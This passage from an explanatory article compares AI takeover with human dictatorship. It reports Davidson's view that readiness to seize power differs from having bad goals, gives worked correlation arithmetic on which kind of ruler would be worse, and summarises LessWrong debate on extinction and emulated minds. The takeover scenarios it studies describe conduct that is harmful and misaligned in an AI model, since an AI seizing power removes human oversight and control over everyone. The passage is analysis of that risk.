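Davidson thinks this picture is too simple, because wanting to seize power isn't the same as having bad goals. Whether someone wants to seize power depends more on how much they respect the law and other people's freedom. If an AI took over, its developers would have failed to make it cooperative, but they might still have given it fairly good goals. Davidson expects ruthlessness and bad goals to go together more often in humans than in AIs, since the people most willing to seize power tend to be narcissistic, manipulative or callous.

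The formula used earlier for twins can illustrate this. Suppose those who seize power are 2 SDs below average in their respect for limits, and this respect correlates with good values at 0.7 in humans and 0.3 in AIs. The humans who seize power would have an expected score of 0 − 2 × 0.7 × 1 = −1.4, and the AIs would have 1 − 2 × 0.3 × 3 = −0.8, so the AIs would now be the better dictators. If the correlation were 0.7 for AIs too, their expected score would be −3.2, much worse than the humans' score. The answer therefore depends on how strongly ruthlessness correlates with bad goals in each kind of mind, and nobody has measured that in an AI capable of taking over.

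A single score also leaves out some important differences between humans and AIs. Davidson thinks humans are more likely to torment people out of revenge or sadism, whereas an AI with strange goals would have no reason to. A human dictator might also make stupid mistakes more often. On the other hand, many rulers have been cruel because it helped them gain or keep power, and one who was completely secure and extremely rich might become kinder. AI developers may increasingly train their systems to finish tasks rather than to be nice, in which case the good behavior of current systems would be weaker evidence about future ones.

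Readers who discussed the article on LessWrong, a forum popular with AI safety researchers, disagreed most about extinction. Some argued that an AI with unpredictable goals would be much more likely than a human dictator to kill everybody. They reasoned that people mostly want things that only living people can give them, such as love or obedience, and that if humanity survived under a dictator, things might one day improve. Another reader objected, much as Barnett did to Cohen and Hutter, that no human has ever had enough power to test this. Hitler had to keep many people on his side, but a ruler with obedient machines would not need anyone's support and might come to prefer the company of AIs.

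Copied humans would vary as little in their values as humans do only if the copying is accurate. Suppose that engineers emulate a random person, and that errors in the copy are as likely to improve its values as to harm them, with an SD of 2. The SD of the copy's score is then √(1² + 2²), or about 2.2, and 19% of such copies would fall below −2, slightly more than the 16% of AIs in the example. Choosing a donor known to be at +2 would reduce the risk to 2.3%, the same as for a random uncopied human.
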